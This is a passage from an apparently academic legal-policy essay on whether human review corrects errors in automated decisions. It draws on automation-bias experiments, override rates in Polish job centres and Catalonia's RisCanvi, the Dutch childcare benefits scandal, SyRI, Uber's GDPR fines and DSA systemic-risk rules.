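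Platforms could still do more without being asked, such as having an employee check certain account closures in advance. Checking every closure would be unworkable, because more than three quarters of Meta's statements in the second half of 2025, roughly 180 million, concerned accounts, most of them presumably newly created fakes. A narrower rule could cover, for example, accounts that are several years old and have no previous violations. Soza Martínez's account would apparently have met the second condition, since Meta had not objected to his content before.

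Urgency is also a weaker argument for some removals than for others. On Pinterest, the median time between a user posting something and the platform restricting it was 372 days. If a picture has been online for a year, leaving it up two more days while an employee reviews it would rarely do much harm.

The DSA's compromise is reasonable only if complaints reach a competent person. At three minutes a case, reviewing them would take about 2,600 employees across all platforms, so volume is a poor excuse for letting software reject them. A user who can submit only text and three attachments cannot find out how many complaints an employee at Meta reads, but the Commission could, because it can demand internal records and explanations from the largest platforms.

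## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

A reviewer who has the authority, competence, information and time required by the legal test for meaningful involvement, and who reads a complaint in full, may still side with software that is wrong. The GDPR's right to human intervention and the DSA's rule on complaints both rest on the assumption that people can spot and correct wrong results.

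Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias makes them defer to it too readily, as when a loan officer confirms a refusal that was mistakenly based on a previous tenant's phone bill. *Algorithm aversion* means relying on a machine less than its track record justifies, for example after seeing it make a mistake. A loan officer with this aversion might ignore a correct warning about an applicant's debts because the applicant made a good impression.

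Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before the GDPR. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch the gauges in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to report, while students without one missed about 3%.

Later research on criminal justice suggests that whether people predict better than an algorithm may depend on feedback. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that people recruited online could predict reoffending better than COMPAS, an American risk tool. But these participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, as Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. In a follow-up study without this feedback, people did worse than the algorithm. Most reviewers also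 work without it. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment on human oversight with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

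First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They simulated work by adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They simulated a loan by receiving money that tripled in value and deciding how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained software to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" version used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

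That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair software and 477 from the generic software. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those with software whether it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

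The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the advice changed which groups faced discrimination. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair software did not, and the generic software led to discrimination against women and Italians. The JRC's summaries emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow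 the discriminatory system as the fair one.

Both summaries are accurate, and together they show that reviewers who distrust advice still need to scrutinize it. To correct errors, a reviewer has to discount bad advice more than good advice. These professionals discounted both by about the same amount, so they lost much of the benefit of the good advice and were still influenced by some of the bias in the bad advice.

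The participants' own preferences for certain kinds of applicants also influenced their decisions, about equally in all three groups, so the fair software didn't stop people from favouring the applicants they liked. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software.

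The experiment is limited because adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and participants couldn't question an applicant or ask for a document. It also tested whether people resist a general bias against a group, which is harder to see in a single case than an error such as attributing someone else's debt to a person.

A University of Washington experiment on hiring found more deference. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names or membership of an Asian student union signalled their race. Participants first chose without advice, then with suggestions from an AI, which the researchers simulated so they could control its bias. The suggestions were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and participants' choices tended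 to mirror the bias. Participants may have deferred more than the JRC's professionals because most of the candidates were equally qualified, so they had little reason of their own to disagree.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in the field, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to recognise bad advice from an algorithm, even after several rounds of practice and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

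Wilson and colleagues summarise the broadest evidence, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A team can fall short of this standard and still do better than the person would have done unaided. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Teams also tended to gain when the human was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

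### How much error a reviewer removes

A short calculation shows why a better machine can make review less useful. Let *e* be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The share of wrong results after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the new errors the reviewer adds. Suppose software refuses 10,000 loan applicants and is wrong about 1,000 of them, so *e* is 10%. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors corrects 200 wrong refusals. But if the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,000 correct refusals, that adds 180 new errors. Reviewing all 10,000 files therefore produces a net gain of 20 correct decisions, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.8%.

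| Machine error (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct results overturned (f) | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 2% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 5.8% |

Review reduces error only if *ec* is larger than *(1 − e)f*. When the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer's catch rate must be more than nine times the rate of wrongful reversals. At a 1% error rate, it must be more than 99 times as high, and the reviewer in the third row nearly triples the number of errors. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding of losses where the AI outperformed the human.

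The formula counts all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. A bank that cares far more about wrongly refusing applicants than about the occasional loan to someone who can't repay may reasonably accept the reviewer in the second row. A prison service weighing an unjustly denied parole against a violent crime has a much harder choice, which the formula can't settle.

### How often officials overrule the computer

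Public agencies seldom know *c* or *f*, but some have counted how often staff override the computer's result. In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, using a score based on 24 pieces of data. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were in the third group, and in practice the job centres offered them little.

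Clerks had the final say, but early statistics indicated that they overrode the automated result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Overrides were rare mainly because clerks lacked time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Clerks in Poland's job centres probably did not agree with the computer's profiling of unemployed people 99% of the time. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, found that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. Changes made for that last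 reason did not necessarily correct errors. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court had ruled that parliament should have defined the data the system used.

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, among other things. Staff interview inmates, normally every six months, and enter up to 43 risk factors. The software rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the rating fits the case. The rating informs decisions on parole and prison leave.

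Prison staff in Catalonia rarely disagree with the RisCanvi algorithm. Telos, a Spanish magazine, cites a report in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* that prison professionals had contradicted it in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses. An official in the Catalan justice department says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases.

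An auditor who knows how often reviewers overturn automated decisions also needs to know how often the software is wrong. Two offices could each overturn 3.2% of decisions, without overturning any correct ones, and still differ greatly in how many errors they miss. If the first office's software is wrong in 3.2% of cases, its reviewers catch every error. If the second office's software is wrong in 40% of cases, its reviewers catch only 8% of the errors, and 36.8% of all decisions remain wrong.

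In *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, Dribia Data Research found that the full version of the algorithm had failed to rate as high-risk 81% of the people who later reoffended and had wrongly given that rating to about 6% of those who didn't. Dribia attributes this to cut-off points that favour avoiding false alarms. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) examined 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 39% were followed by a new prison sentence within five years.

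These figures come from different samples, and the audit counted a medium rating as a miss. Still, the tool's misses must have been far more common than its users' objections, so the low override rate doesn't show that the tool is nearly always right. It doesn't prove that the staff were careless either, because some people reoffend for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and a psychologist who disagrees with a medium rating may have no better evidence. Staff also use their judgement earlier, when they decide what to record for each risk factor, so some agreement with the final rating is to be expected.

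Other findings make it more plausible that reviewers play a passive role. An audit covered by Euronews (2024) described the exact calculations behind each risk as "opaque", and frontline staff seemed confused about how the tool arrives at its final rating, which would make its errors harder for them to correct. In a study of RisCanvi and a police tool for domestic violence cases, Martínez Cristóbal argues that professionals set aside their own judgement partly because of automation bias and partly because their institutions press them to be cautious. The study relies on legal texts, technical evaluations and institutional documents, so it can't measure how much each cause contributes.

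### Does a duty of oversight protect bad systems?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Green's main concern is that an agency can adopt a flawed system it could not otherwise justify by promising that an employee will check the results. The promise reassures the public and satisfies the law but does little to reduce errors. When the system harms someone, the agency can blame the employee who signed the decision, even though that employee lacked the time and information to do better. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that oversight policies allow agencies "to shirk accountability for any harms that result".

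The two public systems fit this account fairly well. Poland presented its profiling as an advisory tool, but the law gave unemployed people no right to learn the logic behind their profile, challenge it or demand human intervention. In Catalonia, judges consider that the prison administration, not the algorithm, makes the decision, which makes it very hard for inmates to appeal against a rating. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR "has a big hole for these cases". The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed that gap where the GDPR applies.

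Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve that justification.

One reply is that review has value even when it corrects few errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, links it to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person accountable for the decision, even if the result stays the same. This is a good argument for hearing people who ask to be heard, but a much weaker one for having a clerk confirm the profiles of people who never learn of the review and so don't feel listened to.

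Another reply is that people have information the software lacks. In a research project on lending, HIIG concluded that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The JRC's participants believed they could judge an applicant's specific situation better than software, but their confidence alone is weak evidence, since most would have earned more by following its advice.

Better evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff, unlike the professionals in the JRC study, were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's allegations, whereas the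 software used administrative records.

Green's argument is therefore a strong objection to justifying the use of a system by pointing to human oversight, but a much weaker objection to review as a remedy for someone who contests a decision. An agency with evidence like Allegheny County's could also provide the proof he demands, though most agencies have never looked for such evidence.

### Checking every case and reviewing a contested one

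The experiments and override rates mostly concern routine checking, in which a reviewer sees the machine's result and much of the information the machine used. But people usually invoke the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR to object to a decision, and the objection can contain new evidence.

People who know that a decision is wrong have more reason to object, so errors are likely to be more common among contested decisions. The reviewer also has a better chance of finding them. Someone checking thousands of files has no reason to doubt a €640 phone debt, but can check it by comparing two dates if the applicant has supplied a tenancy agreement.

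In the same example, 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong. This time, 200 people object, including 80 whom the software wrongly refused. If the new evidence lets the reviewer correct 80% of these errors, that fixes 64 decisions. If the reviewer also wrongly approves 5% of the other 120, that adds six mistakes. The net gain is 58 correct decisions from 200 files, compared with 20 from 10,000 files under routine checking.

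But 936 wrong refusals still stand, nearly all because the applicants never objected. When a review confirms a fault, the lender can find some of these by checking other files for the same fault.

The figures in this example are invented, and real ones are scarce. Platforms reversed 30% of the moderation decisions that users appealed, far more than the override rates in Poland or Catalonia, but the kinds of decisions differ and the users chose to appeal. None of the experiments described here let the affected person reply to the machine's result. A reviewer who sees the original score before reading the objection could still defer to the score, so new evidence may not eliminate automation bias.

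### Automation bias in Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14(4)(b) also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

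Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It mentions no others, including algorithm aversion, the bias the JRC diagnosed. They warn that providers may respond by encouraging overseers to reject too many results. The legislature may have preferred human mistakes to machine control, but that does not help an applicant who loses a justified approval because an overseer distrusts the software.

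The provider bears the duty but controls only some of the causes. It can change the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and the consequences of a wrong decision depend largely on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Polish clerks' lack of time and fear of their supervisors were problems of this kind, which a warning on the screen would not have solved. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together and extend the duty to deployers as far as they control the causes.

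The requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act to make overseers aware of automation bias will be difficult to enforce. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, but Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 demands measures that work. A single decision rarely proves bias, so courts would probably rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the time stamps of decisions.

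The experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers its hiring software fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who accepts this result may have deferred to the machine, or may have reasoned that a difference of one candidate in so small a group doesn't prove the software unfair.

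Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendment, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and assessing the risk of reoffending. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use may be exempt, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This deadline appears to apply to RisCanvi.

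### Which measures have evidence behind them

Warning people about the danger, the measure closest to the wording of Article 14, has weak support. The JRC's researchers told participants that the generic software might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as the fair software. That warning was about discrimination, not over-reliance, and it may have helped a little, since the experiment had no group that used the generic software without a warning. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by only 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. Psychologists still dispute how well such tests predict behaviour.

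Explanations can even make people less likely to correct a model's errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people accepted a model's advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. An explanation may still be essential for the person who contests a decision, because that person knows which facts are false and the reviewer often doesn't.

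Sargeant and colleagues examine a different approach, which directs the reviewer's attention to cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. They measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy. If the model gives an outcome the probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when the model gives both outcomes equal probability. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the system would intervene whenever *p* is between roughly 19% and 81%.

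The system can then hide the prediction and let the person decide alone, or show it with a yellow warning flag. Hiding it helps only if people do better than the model on hard cases, which Sargeant and colleagues doubt. They prefer the flag for reasons of UK law but leave open whether it improves decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty. A flag also can't expose an error that leaves the model's confidence high, such as a debt recorded against the wrong person.

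Asking reviewers to judge the case before they see the machine's result looks more promising. Portela and colleagues had participants predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then showed them the prediction of a RisCanvi-like model and let them revise their own. Accuracy improved slightly in all groups, and professionals and students in relevant fields did better than people recruited online. The study didn't test whether the same people would have done worse if they had seen the model's prediction first. But an initial judgement gives the organisation a record of the reviewer's own view.

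Portela and colleagues cite research in which people predicted violence more accurately from numerical risks than from categories such as "low" and "high". RisCanvi's validators work with three categories, so two inmates with almost the same estimated risk can receive different labels. A validator who sees only the label can't tell when an inmate's estimated risk is close to a cutoff.

None of these measures is reliable enough for an organisation to assume that its reviewers will catch errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, and Green similarly wants evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. A lender could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by giving them files with planted mistakes, and how many correct results they overturn by giving them files it knows to be correct. If it also thoroughly checked a random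 sample of the software's decisions, it could estimate the software's error rate, the third number in the formula, and work out whether its reviewers reduce errors or add to them.

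## How far individual rights protect groups

A lender can plant mistakes in files to learn how many errors its reviewers catch, but this does not show which applicants bear the remaining errors. A bank with careful reviewers may still wrongly refuse people from one part of town three times as often as everyone else. This is *group harm*, in which a system treats a category of people worse and people can detect it only by comparing many cases. Human intervention under the GDPR, review under the LGPD and complaints under the DSA all deal with one case at a time.

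### What a single file leaves out

Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a customer who is refused a loan on a bank's website can't see whether the software also refuses a disproportionate share of women. A discrimination claim depends on this comparison. *Indirect discrimination* means that an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin, at a disproportionate disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The victim first has to show the disproportionate effect, and the bank can then still argue that the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. An explanation under the GDPR is of limited use here because it concerns the applicant's own data. She may learn that her address lowered her score by 30 points, but not how other applicants' addresses affected their scores.

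The bank's reviewer opens the same file, finds the address correct and has little reason to look further. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of an employer who trains software to find good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. Poorer people may live further from work and arrive late more often because of traffic. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the software will score them lower even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Every fact in a rejected applicant's file can be true, because the fault is in what the employer chose to predict, and a reviewer of one application usually can't change that.

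A successful review also doesn't have to change the software. If the reviewer approves the loan, the bank has done what Article 22(3) requires, but the model can still make the same mistake about someone with a similar profile. The bank's duty to correct inaccurate data doesn't solve this problem, because a model that gives too much weight to an address contains no inaccurate data about anyone.

### How review can widen a gap

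Suppose a lender's software decides loan applications from 10,000 people in the north of a city and 10,000 in the south. It wrongly refuses 500 people in the north and 1,500 in the south. Of those wrongly refused, 10% in the north and 4% in the south ask for a review, and half of the reviews succeed.

| | North | South | South ÷ north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 500 | 1,500 | 3.0 |
| Ask for a review | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
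| Get the decision changed | 25 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Still wrongly refused | 475 | 1,470 | 3.1 |

Review has helped 55 people and harmed nobody, yet southerners are now slightly worse off relative to northerners than before. If *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who ask and *s* is the share of their reviews that succeed, review corrects a share *as* of the errors. The new ratio is:

old ratio × (1 − *as* in the south) / (1 − *as* in the north)

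In this example, the ratio after review is 3 × 0.98 / 0.95, or about 3.09. The ratio rises whenever review corrects a smaller share of the errors in the south than in the north. Reviews succeed equally often in both places, so the ratio rises here only because 10% of wrongly refused northerners asked for review, compared with 4% of southerners. If 10% of southerners had asked too, the ratio would have stayed at 3.0.

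These rates are invented. People with less time, money or confidence probably complain less, but a good advice centre in the south could reverse the pattern. The success rates might also differ, since the professionals' own preferences for certain applicants affected their decisions in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

The result also depends on the measure. The difference between the two groups fell from 1,000 wrong refusals to 995, and more southerners than northerners won their reviews. A lender could truthfully report both facts. It could also see 60 complaints from the south and 50 from the north, and conclude that its software treats the two areas about equally.

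Encouraging people to ask for a review would help only up to a point. Even if every wrongly refused applicant in the south asked for one and half of them succeeded, 750 wrong refusals would remain, more than the north had before any reviews. To bring the south down to the north's level, the lender has to change the model.

A lender could instead send the model's uncertain cases to employees without waiting for complaints. Sargeant and colleagues warn that this can widen disparities too. Lenders often have thinner or messier credit histories for groups they served badly in the past, so the model is more often unsure about them. These applicants then wait longer and depend more on individual loan officers' judgement, while others with similar creditworthiness get a quick and consistent answer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that British equality law can treat this difference in procedure as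 a disadvantage in itself, before anyone knows whether the decisions were worse.

### Groups that no discrimination law names

Unlike southerners or women, the groups a model sorts applicants into may have no name. For example, it may group people who filled in the form at night on an old phone. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that most discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, so they don't apply if a system creates a class that doesn't correlate with any of them. The treatment can still be unfair, for example if it makes poor people consistently pay more. Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote this study for the Council of Europe in 2018 and the article on discrimination law in 2020. Both reappeared online in 2025, but they predate the DSA and the SCHUFA judgment.

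The theory of *group privacy* starts from the same gap. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2014 that those who analyse large data sets are usually interested in a type of person rather than a particular individual, much as fishermen try to catch a shoal rather than one sardine. Data protection law, however, gives rights to individuals. In *Group Privacy*, a 2017 collection that Floridi edited with Linnet Taylor and Bart van der Sloot, several contributors considered whether groups could have a privacy interest of their own, beyond the interests of their members. In 2022, Sandra Wachter instead proposed extending discrimination law to groupings that people cannot recognise, understand or change, because such a category can be hard to escape, much as an inborn characteristic is.

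The theory is hard to apply because someone has to exercise a group's right. People who apply for loans at night on old phones don't know that they form a group, have no spokesperson, and may belong to a different group after the lender retrains its model. Michele Loi and Markus Christen also objected in 2020 that a strong group right against inferences would restrict other people's freedom to study society. Epidemiologists who link smoking to cancer draw an inference about smokers, and many smokers might have objected to it.

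A more basic objection is that every wrong refusal harms a particular person. On this view, the people affected don't need a new rights holder, only a way to combine their claims and someone with access to the overall figures. This seems right for women or southerners, whom existing law already covers at least in part. It is less satisfying for the invented classes, whose members may have no individual claims to combine. They would have to rely on the GDPR's general requirement that processing be fair, which gives little guidance on when a statistically useful distinction becomes unfair. Lenders have to distinguish between applicants somehow, so a law protecting unnamed groups would need a test of which distinctions are acceptable. None of the proposals has won general agreement.

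### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It demanded repayment of whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost homes and jobs. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

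Software was one of the causes. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly. They could therefore see that an individual application had been flagged, but not that foreigners were being flagged more often than other people. Other parts of the scandal, including the harsh repayment rule and a fraud team that targeted the clients of particular childcare agencies, had little to do with the model.

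Many parents used the individual remedies that were available throughout, but they mostly lost. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that a parent who had made any mistake had to repay everything. The pattern emerged when people compared cases. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many parents who had used the same agency and whose benefits the authority had stopped together. The National Ombudsman examined 232 such families in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents.

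Article 22 of the GDPR did almost nothing to protect parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It did not yet apply for most of the period, and an official made the decision to stop a benefit after the system produced a score. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, it found that the tax authority had no legal basis for using nationality and had processed data unfairly, and it called the use of nationality discriminatory. Parents received compensation through a general scheme, starting at €30,000 for each recognised victim, rather than through reviews of automated decisions.

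### SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from many government files to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Jacobson (2020) reported in *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* that privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens sued the state. They did not wait for refusals, and they argued, among other things, that the authorities used SyRI mainly in low-income areas.

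The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check whether SyRI linked suspicion to poverty or an immigrant background. The law also didn't require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

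The claimants had also invoked Article 22. The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, though it had no legal effect by itself. But the court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions in the sense of the GDPR, because it could decide the case without answering that question. It used the GDPR's principles, such as transparency, to interpret Article 8.

The court's remedy covered everyone, because the state could not keep using SyRI without a valid law. No individual had to prove that they had lost their benefit because of a flag. But the ruling did not compensate those already flagged or prevent new legislation. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law on sharing data between agencies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

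### Impact assessments and collective claims under the GDPR

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment in advance, which is the obvious place for the lender to discover that it wrongly refuses three times as many southerners. But Article 35 doesn't expressly require error rates for different groups, and the lender need not publish the result. It must seek the views of those affected only "where appropriate". Comparing ethnic groups is harder still, because the GDPR restricts the collection of data about ethnic origin.

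Most data protection impact assessments stay inside the organisation, so outsiders mainly learn about failures. The Italian data protection authority's 2021 decision against Foodinho cited the lack of an assessment. In 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, including €450,000 for waiting more than a year to consult its data protection officer about the assessment. These cases show that regulators enforce the duty, but not how often an assessment has led an organisation to repair or abandon a model.

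The evidence is better for collective complaints. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained about Uber on behalf of 171 drivers. CNIL, the French data protection authority, passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces three fines against Uber to that complaint. These included €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

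The third fine, of €824,990,000 in August 2026, concerned Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has since stopped the practice but has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews, so the courts will again have to examine what the reviewers did.

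The fine is the strongest evidence so far that Article 22 can protect a group. The authority examined a practice instead of 171 individual files, and the change benefits drivers who never complained. But the fine came six years after the complaint, and fines don't compensate anyone.

WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a new collective action against Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for the company in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK since December 2020. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber violates Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides. The foundation wants Uber to stop, destroy the data it used to train the models and pay damages. The claim could affect 100,000 drivers in the UK alone, according to *Court case against Uber for unfair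 pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

WIE International combined many individual access requests to obtain its evidence. From the ride data, the consultancy Oxera estimated that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch sample earned less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British sample, the share was 66.7%, with an average loss of £5,337. A single driver could hardly establish this, since earnings also change with demand, fuel prices and working hours. The estimates are preliminary, WIE International commissioned them, and drivers who request their data may be those with the most reason to be unhappy. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

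Loan applicants who are refused can also sue collectively. Since 2023 an EU directive has required every member state to let qualified organisations sue on behalf of consumers, including for violations of the GDPR. The directive doesn't cover workers, who depend on national laws like the Dutch one that WIE International is using.

### Brazil's discrimination audit and collective suits

Of the three laws' articles on automated decisions, only Article 20 of the LGPD provides for a discrimination audit. The ANPD may carry out this audit when a company keeps its criteria secret, so one applicant's unanswered question can lead it to examine how the software treats everyone. In the example, the ANPD could demand the figures for north and south, which the applicant could not get.

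The trigger for this audit is badly chosen, though, because a company that openly uses a discriminatory criterion keeps nothing secret and so doesn't meet it. A company that answers every request with a vague list of factors doesn't meet it either, unless the ANPD treats vagueness as withholding. The ANPD can still investigate under its general powers and suspend the processing if it finds a violation. It doesn't appear to have published any audit under Article 20, and with its current workload it is unlikely to begin many soon.

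Brazilian courts are a more promising route. The LGPD lets people defend their data rights collectively, and public prosecutors, public defenders and associations had already been bringing collective suits for decades. In 2018 the consumer institute Idec sued the operator of a São Paulo metro line over advertising screens with cameras that estimated passengers' emotions, age and gender. In 2023 the state's court of justice raised the collective damages to 500,000 reais. No passenger had to show a personal loss, which would have been almost impossible. But the case concerned the collection of images, not decisions about people, so it doesn't prove that a collective suit can correct a discriminatory score.

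### Systemic risks under the DSA

Suppose a platform's hate-speech filter removes many harmless posts in Romani because its developers had few examples in that language. Even if every affected user complained and won, the filter would go on making the same mistake. The DSA has separate rules that could address this for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, including the effects of their moderation systems on freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for an independent audit each year under Article 37 and give researchers access to data under Article 40.

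The Commission has enforced some of these duties. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without assessing its risks first. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and in August it made binding TikTok's promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The case took less than four months and protected all users at once. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

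Neither case concerned a group whose posts a platform wrongly removed, and no DSA decision so far seems to concern one either. The largest platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, but they wrote the assessments themselves and chose the auditors, so these documents aren't enough to establish whether a filter treats speakers of different languages equally. The public database of statements of reasons isn't enough either, because it omits personal data and many of its entries are unreliable.

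Researchers could do better with internal data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can ask the largest platforms for non-public data to study systemic risks. A linguist could compare how often a platform restores posts in Romani and in Slovak after a complaint, or better, have speakers of both languages check a random sample of removals. It is too early to tell whether platforms will cooperate. Researchers also can't order a platform to repair its filter, and only the Commission can fine it over what they find.

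### A role for workers' representatives

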